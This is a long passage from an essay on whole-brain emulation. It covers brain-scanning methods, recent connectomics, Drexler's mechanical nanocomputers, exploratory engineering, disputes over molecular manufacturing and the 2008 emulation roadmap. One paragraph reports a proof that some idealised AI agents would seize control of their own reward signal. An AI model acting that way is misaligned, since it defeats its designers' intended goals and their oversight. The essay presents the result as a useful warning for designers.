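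Putting the pieces back together is harder to judge. The electron microscopes of 2008 could not handle slices more than a millimetre or two wide, so researchers would have to cut the brain into blocks first, and every cut destroys some tissue. A fibre ten centimetres long would cross about a hundred boundaries between one-millimetre blocks. If software matched the fibre's two ends correctly at 99.9 per cent of boundaries, it would still trace about one such fibre in ten to the wrong place.

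### Taking a brain apart with molecular machines

*Engines of Creation* also introduced disassemblers, molecular machines that would take an object apart and record its structure. In 1994 Merkle proposed using them on a brain. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, he divided it into 3.2 × 10^15 cubes and gave the machines three years to dismantle each one. Sandberg and Bostrom say the cubes are 0.4 microns wide, but that many cubes of that size would fill only a fifth of a litre. The figures fit a human brain if each cube has a volume of 0.4 cubic microns, which would make it about three-quarters of a micron wide.

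A cube of that size contains roughly 40 billion atoms, so its disassembler would have to remove about 400 a second. That is far slower than the million motions a second that Drexler expected molecular manipulators to make. Recording the results would be harder. A brain contains about 10^26 atoms, and even at ten bits per atom, the record would be about 100,000 times the size of Merkle's raw images. Like the microscopes, the disassemblers would have to summarise what they found as they worked. But they would find every receptor and ion channel (a protein pore that lets charged atoms through the cell membrane), most of which an electron microscope cannot identify.

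Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no detailed design for a disassembler and expected it to be considerably more complex than an assembler, because it has to handle whatever molecules it encounters rather than parts its designers chose. Large molecules probably won't come out in one piece. Pulling them apart atom by atom breaks chemical bonds, and the fragments may react with each other or with their surroundings before the machine has recorded them. The work would have to take place at low temperature to keep the remaining molecules still.

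Merkle's interest in such machines came partly from cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. The magazine *Cryonics* (1989) published his paper "Molecular Repair of the Brain" in the same autumn as the slicing study. A complete scan need not lead to an emulation. In a later scenario of Merkle's, outlined in *Cryonics* (2018), machines destroy a preserved body while scanning it, software repairs the damage in the data, and the person returns in a biological body.

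Molecular machines might also read a brain without destroying it. The programmer Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called Moravec's surgery a neat idea but added that "the complications here boggle the mind." Sandberg and Bostrom describe a less drastic method he suggested later, in which about 10^12 tiny devices, or ten for each neuron, would settle in or on the cells and record their activity. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had sketched a fibre network that could carry 10^18 bits a second out of a living brain, or ten million for each neuron. Recording once a millisecond whether a neuron has fired takes only a thousand bits a second, so the network would have ample capacity for chemical measurements as well.

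The network would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the volume of blood normally in the brain, and might obstruct the circulation if it ran through the blood vessels. More fundamentally, activity is an uncertain guide to wiring. Two neurons that fire together may be connected, or a third may be driving both. Connections that stay quiet during the recording would not be detected. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the machines could also trace the fibres physically and probe inside the cells, but that too little was known about how such devices would affect living tissue to say whether the method could work.

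### Scanning in 2025 and 2026

Merkle had recommended starting with something small, such as a fruit fly. Researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain in 2024, based on 21 million electron-microscope images from the biologist Davi Bock's laboratory. In September 2026 a second group published the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

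Work on mammals has covered larger volumes but only parts of brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense reconstruction in a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. The human sample of similar size is 0.00007 per cent of a brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole mouse brain would take up about half an exabyte (5 × 10^17 bytes), and those of a human brain between 1 and 1.4 zettabytes, close to what the 1989 and 2008 plans imply.

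Microscopes with many beams now exist, and the slowest step is now analysing the images. In 2001 a person needed one or two hours to trace the membranes in one cubic micron. At that rate, a human brain would take more than 100 billion years of continuous work. Programs now do most of the tracing. One kind starts from one pixel and spreads outward to every pixel that seems to belong to the same cell. But a program that misreads one faint membrane can join two neurons or cut one in half, so people have to check the results. Recent methods have reduced the errors about tenfold, but checking still limits how far the cost can fall. Merkle hoped that computers would analyse a cube of tissue 100 microns wide without human help in perhaps a decade. Januszewski and Jain write that in 2026 a fly's brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

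Two other kinds of microscopy may help. X-ray microscopes can image thicker slices than electron microscopes, and do it faster. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls everything in it evenly apart, which makes finer detail visible under an ordinary light microscope. A light microscope resolves about 200 nanometres, which corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original tissue if it swells twentyfold in each direction. The method also works with fluorescent labels that attach to particular molecules, which electron microscopy handles poorly. But twentyfold swelling would increase a human brain's volume 8,000 times, to about 11,000 litres, so this method needs slicing too.

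*State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets a threshold of $1 billion for a complete map of a mouse brain, besides the $100 billion for a human brain. These are budgets a project might plausibly get, and nobody has offered to do the work for those prices. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so $1 billion allows about $14 for each. Merkle's $1 billion would have allowed about a cent for each neuron in a human brain. At the zebrafish projects' price of about $100 a neuron, mapping the mouse brain would cost about $7 billion.

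Prices per neuron do not transfer well from small brains to large ones, because large brains have much more tissue per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in a cubic millimetre at about 3.5 million in a fly, 160,000 in a mouse and 70,000 in a human. Imaging a human brain therefore means imaging about fifty times as much tissue per neuron as imaging a fly's. Estimates by volume are less encouraging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain as a project for $10 million or more, or at least $1 million per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would cost over a trillion dollars.

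Few of the people with the best microscopes are trying to map a human brain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock now wants to build a service for smaller comparative projects, which biologists without access to such microscopes have requested.

### What a still image leaves out

Even a perfect set of electron-microscope images would not be enough to run a model, because the heavy metals that make membranes visible also change the tissue's chemistry. The blog post *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), about a map of a piece of cortex, notes that the cells' shapes survive but researchers can only infer how the cells worked and which drugs or transmitters they responded to.

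Some of these inferences are fairly safe. Most synapses in the cortex are one of two visibly different types. Those with a thick dark band on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. Merkle knew of no exceptions in 1989, although Sandberg and Bostrom mention some. The packets of transmitter inside a synapse also give clues. Large packets with dark centres contain either small proteins or one of a few transmitters such as dopamine, but the images do not show which of those transmitters.

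The strength of a synapse is harder to read. Merkle cited an experiment in which training changed the appearance of a particular synapse in sea snails, in a way that matched its change in strength. Later work found that a synapse's size and curvature probably change when it strengthens, so its shape carries some information about its strength. But many synapses are "silent" because their membranes lack AMPA receptors, the proteins that normally respond to the transmitter glutamate. A silent synapse looks the same as an active one under an electron microscope, though stimulation can switch it on. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an emulation may need a scan that detects AMPA receptors, even if the other images are very sharp.

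The same difficulty arises for whole neurons. Studies have had conflicting results on whether the shape of a common type of large cortical cell predicts its pattern of firing. Gene activity may be a better guide, since the genes for certain ion channels are more active in cells where those channels carry more current. Modellers can also adjust the channels in a simulated neuron until it fires like the real one, but very different combinations of channel settings can produce the same firing. A model fitted this way may therefore match every recording and still behave differently from the real neuron when, say, a drug blocks one of the channels.

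Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating these quantities from images the hardest and least understood part of the work. They suggested array tomography, in which researchers stain the same thin slices with successive sets of fluorescent labels and then image them with an electron microscope. This shows both a synapse's shape and which molecules are present there. Labelling is still far from complete. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a survey of perhaps 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue among the projects that still need funding.

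The best way to find out how much a neuron's structure reveals about its behaviour is to measure both in the same cells. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of one larval zebrafish's brain, and a forthcoming one that adds molecular types to the wiring of a whole zebrafish brain. In June 2026 Chinese scientists announced that they had measured gene activity, structure and function together in single neurons, according to 人民网's *全球首次！我国科学家实现单神经元三模态完整解析* (2026), a report on the People's Daily website. With enough of these combined measurements, researchers could learn to predict a synapse's strength from its appearance and test the predictions on other cells. They would still need to check a good result from fish in humans, because the link between a neuron's shape and its behaviour may differ between species.

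An image also leaves out the neurons' activity at the moment of death. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very unlikely that an emulation would need this information. If it did, no method that starts with a preserved brain would work.

### Which routes need molecular manufacturing

Slicing uses knives, microscopes, stains and software that already work on small samples. Merkle chose it partly to show that the brain could be mapped without more speculative technology such as molecular manufacturing. Slicing is still too slow, and it lacks reliable tracing and a way to recover the chemistry. Better labels might reveal the chemistry, but if an emulation needs the state of individual proteins throughout the brain, slicing might not be able to provide it.

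Disassemblers and recording devices inside every neuron need molecular manufacturing, to make parts so small and to make enough of them. Whether anyone can build such machines is a separate dispute. Moravec did not specify how to make his surgeon's hand, but it has to connect with millions of cells at once and remove them without disturbing their neighbours. It is hard to see how ordinary manufacturing could produce it. Sandberg and Bostrom class his procedure as a coarser form of molecular disassembly.

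## Mechanical nanocomputers and exploratory engineering

In 1986 Drexler proposed an artificial brain with a mechanical nanocomputer beside every synapse, but he said little about how the computers would work. He supplied a design in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), written at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and in the book that grew out of it, *Nanosystems* (1992). One of the book's sixteen chapters covers the computer. The others start with the forces between atoms and build up to bearings, gears, motors and a desktop factory that could build more factories.

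On the first page Drexler lists capabilities that he considered both physically possible and practical. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, compares the list with the calculations later in the book. He is a sympathetic critic who planned to test some of the chemistry himself. These entries matter most for a thinking machine:

| Capability | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|
| Volume of a logic gate | about 10^-26 m³, or 10 cubic nanometres |
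| Switching time | about 0.1 nanoseconds |
| Heat per switching operation | under 10^-21 joules |
| Efficiency | 10^16 instructions per second per watt |
| Heat removed from a cubic centimetre | about 100,000 watts |
| Speed of a compact parallel computer | 10^21 instructions per second |

The last figure is a thousand times the speed of today's largest supercomputers.

### Logic from sliding rods

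The working parts are stiff rods about a nanometre wide, with small knobs on their sides, that slide lengthwise through channels in a solid housing. Where two rods cross at right angles, whether the first has moved determines whether its knob blocks a knob on the second. A clock mechanism then pulls the second rod, which slides only if it isn't blocked. The principle dates back at least to the 1840s, when Thomas Fowler built a calculating machine from sliding wooden rods.

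Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods, and each input rod blocks it until the clock pulls that input rod. The output rod can slide only if both inputs have moved. If a moved input counts as 1 and a moved output counts as 0, the output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. The output rod can serve as an input to the next gate, because a designer can place a knob on it to block the next rod either before or after the output rod moves.

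Registers store results between steps by keeping a tiny ball on one side or the other of a barrier. To clear a register, the machine lowers the barrier, which lets the ball wander over both sides, and a spring-loaded rod then pushes the ball to the 0 side. The push turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat, which is close to the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. If the clock withdraws the rods in reverse order, a gate erases nothing and loses energy only to friction and vibration.

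Drexler's example of a processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives its power as about 60 nanowatts and its speed as about a billion operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

10^9 / (6 × 10^-8) ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second per watt

Rintamaki could not find an explicit derivation of the efficiency figure in *Nanosystems*, and called it plausible but very vague. The figure can be derived from Freitas's numbers. Each gate loses 0.013 × 10^-21 joules per cycle to friction, so a million gates running at a billion cycles a second use 13 nanowatts. If the processor clears every register once a cycle, erasing those bits uses another 29 nanowatts, more than twice the power lost to friction.

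The compact computer's speed follows from the two figures above it in the table. Drexler thought a cubic centimetre could shed 100,000 watts of heat, which at 10^16 instructions per second per watt allows 10^21 instructions per second. The trillion processors needed would fill only about 6 per cent of that volume, leaving the rest for memory, wiring and cooling pipes.

Drexler had not calculated how heat would get from the 1986 sapphire block into the water. *Nanosystems* works out the cooling in more detail. The coolant is pentane, a light liquid hydrocarbon, carrying tiny packages of ice. With ice filling 40 per cent of its volume, the mixture is 3.6 times as viscous as plain pentane, but each litre absorbs 120 kilojoules as the ice melts. Removing 100,000 watts therefore takes 0.83 litres a second. If the inlet pipes cover half of one face of the cube, the coolant enters at about 17 metres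 per second. The pipes then branch repeatedly, like blood vessels. Rintamaki points out that this calculation is for 273 kelvin, the melting point of ice, rather than the 300 kelvin in Drexler's list.

### Why Drexler chose a slower machine

Electronic switches are faster than mechanical ones because electrons are thousands of times lighter than atomic nuclei. Freitas estimates that mechanical gates can switch in 50 picoseconds at best, and that electronic ones could be a thousand to ten thousand times faster. The 12-picosecond transistor that Drexler cited in 1986 was eight times faster than the mechanical gate he proposed in 1992.

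Drexler chose rods because he could calculate what they would do. An engineer can treat a rod as a mass on a spring and then correct for heat and quantum effects. The behaviour of an electronic device a few nanometres across depends on quantum effects from the start, and Drexler did not trust the available models, so he left nanoelectronics out of the book. Rintamaki dislikes that choice and expects the main advantage of rods to be their small size. He models a gate on a 2024 chip as a cube 24 nanometres wide, about 1,400 times the volume of Drexler's gate, and estimates that it uses about 10^-18 joules per switch.

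This slowness limits how fast an emulated mind could run. At a speedup of a million, a subjective millisecond lasts one nanosecond, long enough for a gigahertz processor to carry out one instruction. At a speedup of a thousand, the processor can carry out a thousand instructions in a subjective millisecond. Signal delays also limit speed. A mechanical signal travels through diamond at about 10,000 metres per second, so it takes a microsecond to cross one centimetre, about a thousandth of the time a nerve signal takes to cross the brain. A rod-based machine could hold an enormous number of brain models, but it could run one a million times faster than a brain only if each processor needed to do very little computation and something faster than rods carried the long-distance signals.

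### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called this kind of work "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering". LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* explains that an ordinary engineer's design leads to a product, while an exploratory engineer's design leads to an understanding of what future factories could produce. The exploratory engineer can therefore skip much of the usual design work. Drexler seldom looked for the best design or specified every part of a complex one. He proposed no new physical principles. Where a calculation was uncertain, he preferred rejecting a device that might have worked to accepting one that might not.

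The best possible computer must perform at least as well as any particular design, so the rod computer sets a lower bound on what is possible. An upper bound is much harder to prove, because it has to cover designs that nobody has thought of. Since Drexler was only setting a lower bound, he could choose slow parts. If electronics would be faster, the limit is higher than his design shows.

A lower bound holds only if every essential part of the design works. Drexler argued that engineers have an advantage over scientists here because, as *Drexler on Engineering* quotes him, scientists look for the one correct theory, but engineers need only one workable option among several. If a designer has five independent ways to make a joint, each with an even chance of working, the chance that all five fail is only about 3 per cent. But a machine also needs many different parts to work at once. If it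 has ten essential subsystems, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 35 per cent. Safety margins are meant to raise each of those chances close to 100 per cent. They can do this for errors in a known quantity, such as the strength of a beam, but they help less against an effect the designer has overlooked.

The method also does not predict when anyone will build the device. In his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler described his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". He sketched a route in *Nanosystems*, working backward from diamond-building machines to softer ones made of proteins and similar molecules, but the computer's performance does not depend on that route. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, thought that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He guessed that people had come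 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. He objected that Drexler expected the technology to arrive suddenly but gave no argument for this.

Charles Babbage's Difference Engine illustrates why the two questions should be kept apart. Babbage designed the machine, a calculator made of brass gears, in 1821. Historians built a complete one in 1991, and it worked. Babbage had been right about the machine, but nobody could have predicted from the soundness of his design when it would be built.

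*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives other precedents for exploratory engineering. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that an encyclopaedia would fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. The paper also cites the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, as Drexler had in 1986. These examples show that the method can succeed, but not how often it does, because people remember the proposals that worked.

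Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to apply the method to the behaviour of future AI. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable universe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computation, so they use finite versions instead. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had proved in 2011 that some such agents would seize control of their own reward signal instead of earning rewards as their designers intended.

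They acknowledge that this stretches Drexler's idea. Drexler wanted to show that at least one device can reach a certain performance, and he could add material to a part that might be too weak. Ring and Orseau's result describes how every agent of a certain type behaves. It applies to a real AI only if that AI is of the same type, and no safety margin can make up for a mismatch. The result is still a useful warning because it identifies a fault designers can look for.

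### Asking for experiments

Sandberg and Bostrom adopted their standard for untested designs from Szabo, who developed it partly in response to Drexler. *Falsifiable design* (Szabo, 2007) starts from patent law. An inventor must describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it, and patent offices demand more detail in chemistry than in mechanics or software because chemistry is less predictable. Nobody could build an assembler from *Nanosystems*, but Szabo thought it unreasonable to require that of a long-range proposal. His less demanding requirement was that the description let other people carry out a series of experiments that would either lead to a working device or show that it probably cannot work. He argued that policymakers should treat a design without such a programme of experiments as entertaining science fiction, however consistent its mathematics.

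Szabo was more favorable to Drexler in the comments below the essay. He thought the proposal might be less uncertain than many plans for renewable energy, because it was mostly mechanical and software engineering around "one big chemical uncertainty", whether machines can build things by pressing molecules together. Szabo's earlier essay *Theoretical Applied Science* heartily recommends *Nanosystems*.

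The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2006, when it reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme. Its committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such manufacturing, but did not think anyone could yet reliably predict which reactions would be attainable, or their speeds, error rates and efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that connect with the theoretical models.

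Drexler's supporters had an answer to part of this. A 2004 article in Nanotechnology Now argued that researchers had been wrong to ask scientists to accept their work. Scientists can find a mistake in an engineering calculation, but the rules of their profession do not let them endorse an applied result that nobody has verified, so the article concluded that such results are meant for engineers. This explains why scientists might withhold approval from a sound design, but it gives engineers no reason to trust one, and they too want tests before they commit money. The lower-bound argument also does not fully answer the Council's doubts. If nobody can predict the error rate, it might be too high for any such processor to work, and then the design sets no lower bound.

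A group led by Drexler did produce a research roadmap in 2007. According to Rintamaki, nobody funded it.

### Whether machines can do chemistry

The best-known dispute about Drexler's work concerned Szabo's chemical uncertainty. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, attacked the idea of assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each atom in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the available space, and that atoms would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters that followed.

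Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and the other atoms would stay put because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He compared this with how enzymes speed up reactions in cells and ribosomes build proteins. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they need water and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had that was as precise as an enzyme's and worked without water.

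Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would replace the solvent. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, so a chemist has to find reactants that won't react with any of the wrong molecules, whereas a machine can keep the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still gives the wrong product, the designer can change the reactants or the angle of approach, or choose something else to build. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together controls only a few of the many ways in which their atoms can move. A reaction would usually occur, but it would seldom be the intended one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

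Smalley was wrong about the need for water. In 2003, the year of the exchange, Japanese scientists used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put silicon atoms back. They worked in a vacuum at 78 kelvin. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim about water, though he had heard of some who endorsed Smalley's conclusions.

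The length of the list is a better objection, and neither man could settle it by argument. A computer made almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen might need only a short list, but its reactions would have to be far more reliable than the silicon experiment tested. Drexler's processor weighs about 10^-16 kilograms, which is roughly five billion carbon atoms. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would take about an hour and twenty minutes to build one. If it misplaced one atom in a billion, the average processor would have five misplaced atoms, and fewer than one in a hundred would have none.

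### Surfaces, friction and thermal motion

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), doubted that the parts would work even if someone could make them. Surfaces dominate the behaviour of very small objects. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than those inside, so they tend to rearrange. Nearby surfaces also attract each other strongly, and heat keeps everything in motion. Living cells make use of these effects, but Drexler's machines would have to resist them.

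The usual proposal is to tie up loose surface bonds with a coating of hydrogen atoms, as on ordinary diamond. That works for flat diamond, but each small, curved part needs its own check. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* describes why those checks were difficult in the 2000s. Some researchers used quantum chemistry to study how a tool could add a few atoms, while others used simpler models to simulate the motion of finished gears and bearings. Methods that might have connected these two kinds of work were too slow or too approximate. So researchers could simulate a gear turning smoothly even though nobody had shown how to make it.

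Freitas and Merkle replied to a similar objection about sticking. They traced awareness of the problem to Feynman's 1959 lecture and pointed out that Drexler had analysed it in 1987. His solution was to choose surfaces whose rows of atoms don't line up. As one surface slides over the other, some atoms climb bumps while others go down them, so the forces nearly cancel. An experiment supported him in 2000, when John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one carbon nanotube inside another with very little friction. The Foresight Institute's *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings* (2000) reports that a commentary in *Science* credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique.

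However, nanotubes are unusually smooth, while logic rods have knobs. Rintamaki writes that later studies found more kinds of friction in mechanical nanocomputers than Drexler had counted. If friction in the gates were a thousand times worse, the gates would use 13 microwatts instead of 13 nanowatts, and the processor would do about 200 times fewer operations per watt. Each gate would still use only a little over 1 per cent of the energy of a present-day transistor, so this part of the design has a large margin for error.

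Thermal motion leaves much less room for error. Consider a rod that a spring of stiffness s holds in place. The chance that heat has pushed it a distance d out of position is roughly

exp(−s d² / 2kT)

At room temperature, the chance that thermal motion displaces a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.2 nanometres is about one in 10^21. If the stiffness is a quarter as large, the chance is about six in a million. A gigahertz processor with a million gates would make about one error every twelve days at the higher stiffness, and about six errors every clock cycle at the lower one. The stiffness of the whole assembly matters, so a rigid rod doesn't help if its housing is flexible.

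Drexler knew this and devoted a chapter to thermal motion. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers most of what *Soft Machines* says about positional uncertainty and error correction. If the rods are too loose, a designer can also make them thicker and run them more slowly. That is a good defence of the claim that some mechanical computer would work, but every such change reduces the density or speed that made the computer interesting.

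A comment on the LessWrong post *the hard limits of hard nanotech* suggests that Jones and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. Drexler's first paper on the subject proposed starting with proteins, and *Nanosystems* is mainly about abilities that biology lacks. Jones and Drexler could agree about the next decade of research and still disagree about whether it leads to diamond machines.

### Replacing the rods with hinges

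In 2018 Merkle, Freitas and colleagues published a design for a mechanical computer with no sliding parts. It consists of stiff bars, called links, and rotary joints. In one basic component, a lock, the links connect two inputs so that once either has moved, the other cannot. Combinations of such parts can perform any logical operation without erasing bits.

The joints can be very small, because a single chemical bond can act as an axle. *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines* describes a simulation of one, in which the rotating part hangs between two such bonds inside a rigid diamond-like housing. The researchers estimated friction from the way the part jiggles at rest, since the collisions that jiggle it are the same ones that would slow it down. They found a drag coefficient of 2 × 10^-35 kg m² per second. Multiplying that by the speed of rotation and the angle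 gives the energy lost. For a turn of one radian (57 degrees) in ten nanoseconds, it is

(2 × 10^-35) × 10^8 × 1 = 2 × 10^-27 joules

This is less than a millionth of the Landauer limit and several thousand times less than the loss in one of Drexler's gates. Hinges would therefore answer the objection about friction well, though at about a tenth of the speed. But nobody has made the joint, and the figure covers only one joint in a rigid housing. A whole computer would also lose energy as its links vibrate and its clock drives them, and heat bends longer links more easily.

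### What experimenters have built

Physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler's group at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel, but they have built few mechanical parts this way. In 1996 researchers at IBM in Zurich pushed fullerene molecules along the steps of a copper surface like beads on an abacus. In the same year another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres wide, moved it back and forth with a microscope tip, and noted its resemblance to one of Drexler's gates. The latch shows that blocking works at that size, but it is about fifty times as wide as a logic rod, and its makers did not assemble it atom by atom.

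A 2008 theoretical study described a minimal set of molecular tools for building diamond, which is close to what Szabo had asked for. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won British public funding to test mechanical chemistry with microscopes. As of 2024, Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that directly followed up the diamond proposal. He considered some form of mechanosynthesis to have been achieved, and listed four remaining steps: a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see.

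The statistician Cosma Shalizi read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and believed it, but had changed his mind by 2004. In July 2026 he added reflections to *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page in his online notebook. Molecular technology keeps improving, he writes, but not in the direction Drexler described, and even people Drexler inspired have ended up working with wet, random chemistry. Shalizi does not think they were too stupid or conservative to see Drexler's alternative. He still considers *Engines* a model of serious speculation and doubts that practical nanotechnology would have come so soon without it.

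Rintamaki blames the slow progress partly on lost funding and on the years when chemists treated the subject as pseudoscience. Both explanations could be true. Few people have tried to build diamond machinery, so the lack of results is weak evidence that it can't work. It is stronger evidence that there is no easy first step, because one would have attracted people who needed a result, whatever they thought of Drexler.

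### How far an error would spread

Mistakes in different parts of the design would have very different effects. If the coolant carries away only a tenth as much heat as Drexler calculated, a cubic centimetre can run a tenth as many processors. If a few processors in a trillion are faulty, the computer can stop using them, provided it can identify them. Rintamaki criticises Drexler for assuming that failures happen quickly and are easy to detect. A jammed rod is easy to detect, but a rod that slips once in a billion cycles may spoil many results before anyone notices.

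The rods, the housing, the cooling pipes and the machines that would make them all depend on placing carbon atoms reliably, so an error about the chemistry would affect the whole design. Drexler's calculations for gears, bearings and gates share this dependence, so they are not independent evidence that the computer could be built. Each one shows that a part would work if someone could make it. Together, they support the conclusion that if stiff diamond-like parts can be made reliably, known physics permits a computer of roughly this size and efficiency. Objections about friction have done little to weaken this conclusion, but only experiments can show whether such parts can be made.

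The case for very efficient computers also rests on superconducting switches. Merkle's *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules* (1989) describes one, proposed by the physicist K. K. Likharev, that would lose 10^-24 joules per operation at 4 kelvin and take a nanosecond to switch. An ideal refrigerator would need another 74 joules of work for every joule it removed at that temperature, bringing the total to about 7.5 × 10^-23 joules per operation, some 13,000 times less than a transistor uses today. The switch would not need molecular manufacturing, but it would not fit into ten cubic nanometres. If diamond machinery proves impossible, Drexler's computer could not perform 10^21 instructions a second in a cubic centimetre, but a larger machine might still do the same work on less power.

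## The 2008 roadmap and how much detail an emulation needs

Drexler's mechanical computer would carry out 10^21 instructions a second in a cubic centimetre. That could be enough for a thousand brains or far too little for one, depending on how much of the brain's detail the model has to include. The best-known estimates come from the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. They thank thirteen participants, including Merkle, Freitas, Hanson and several philosophers. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft and tried to meet Szabo's standard of falsifiable design.

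### What would count as success

The roadmap ranks possible achievements. The lowest are a list of the brain's parts at some scale, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which runs as a simulation. A "functional" emulation would run and show activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn as people do without resembling anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation would resemble the original brain more than any other brain and keep most of its memories and skills. For example, a dog's owner should be able to recognise an individual emulation of the dog.

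An individual emulation needs much more data than a generic one. The builders of a generic emulation could fill gaps in a scan with averages from other brains, such as the usual strength of a given type of synapse. In an individual emulation, using averages would erase whatever the person had learned through changes in the strength of those synapses.

Sandberg and Bostrom also list the assumptions that emulation depends on. They assume that brain activity is computable, that engineers can understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them, that a practical computer can run the result, and that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body.

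The assumption about the body looks fairly safe. The spinal cord holds some learned control of movement, but it has only about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 10,000 in the brain, so emulating it too would add very little computation. If the builders emulated someone else's spinal cord instead, the emulation might need months of subjective time to learn to move. Simulating the body's muscles would take about 10^14 FLOPS, and simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several times that. Together, the muscles and surroundings would need less than a thousandth of the computation required by the least demanding plausible brain model that simulates individual neurons.

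### Lasers and turbulence

Scale separation is a much riskier assumption. A system has scale separation when one can predict its large-scale behaviour without modelling the smaller scale in detail, usually because the two scales differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser as their example. Inside it, huge numbers of atoms exchange energy with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field. The light forms patterns called modes, which grow and fade much more slowly than the field oscillates. A physicist can predict the beam accurately using equations for the strengths of the modes alone.

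Turbulent water has eddies of every size, and each size affects the next. Because no gap separates the large eddies from the small ones, according to the roadmap, nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones. The roadmap accepts that whole-brain emulation is likewise infeasible if no level between the atom and the whole brain is separate enough from the levels below it.

The contrast is a little too sharp. Engineers simulate turbulent air around a wing without following the smallest eddies, which they replace with an estimate of their average effect. The simulation puts individual eddies in the wrong places but gets the drag about right, which is enough to estimate fuel use. An emulation that simplified the brain in a similar way might preserve a person's character and memories without predicting their exact words at noon next Tuesday.

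Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. On the other hand, Izhikevich's neuron model reproduces 21 features of real firing using 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces 19 using 1,200. Much of the detail about ion flow therefore makes little difference to when a simple neuron fires. But the comparison leaves out the neuron's branches, where incoming signals can interact in complicated ways before they reach the cell body.

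Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely places for a scale separation were the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the detailed chemistry, and the step from individual molecules to concentrations. They proposed testing this by modelling the same small piece of brain at several levels of detail and checking whether the results differ in ways that matter. The retina was a promising candidate for this test because its layout is simple and scientists know roughly what it does.

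Elsewhere in the brain, it is harder to say which differences matter. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reports a conversation with the neuroscientist Eve Marder, who pointed out that one has to know what a circuit is doing to know which of its details are important. Nobody knows what the circuits in most of the brain are doing. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in it, but the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

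This weakens the claim that emulation avoids the need to understand the brain, because engineers need some idea of a circuit's purpose to decide what they can safely leave out. The roadmap concedes that emulation requires some understanding of this kind. Without it, engineers would have to copy more detail than necessary, which can take enormous resources.

### Eleven levels of detail

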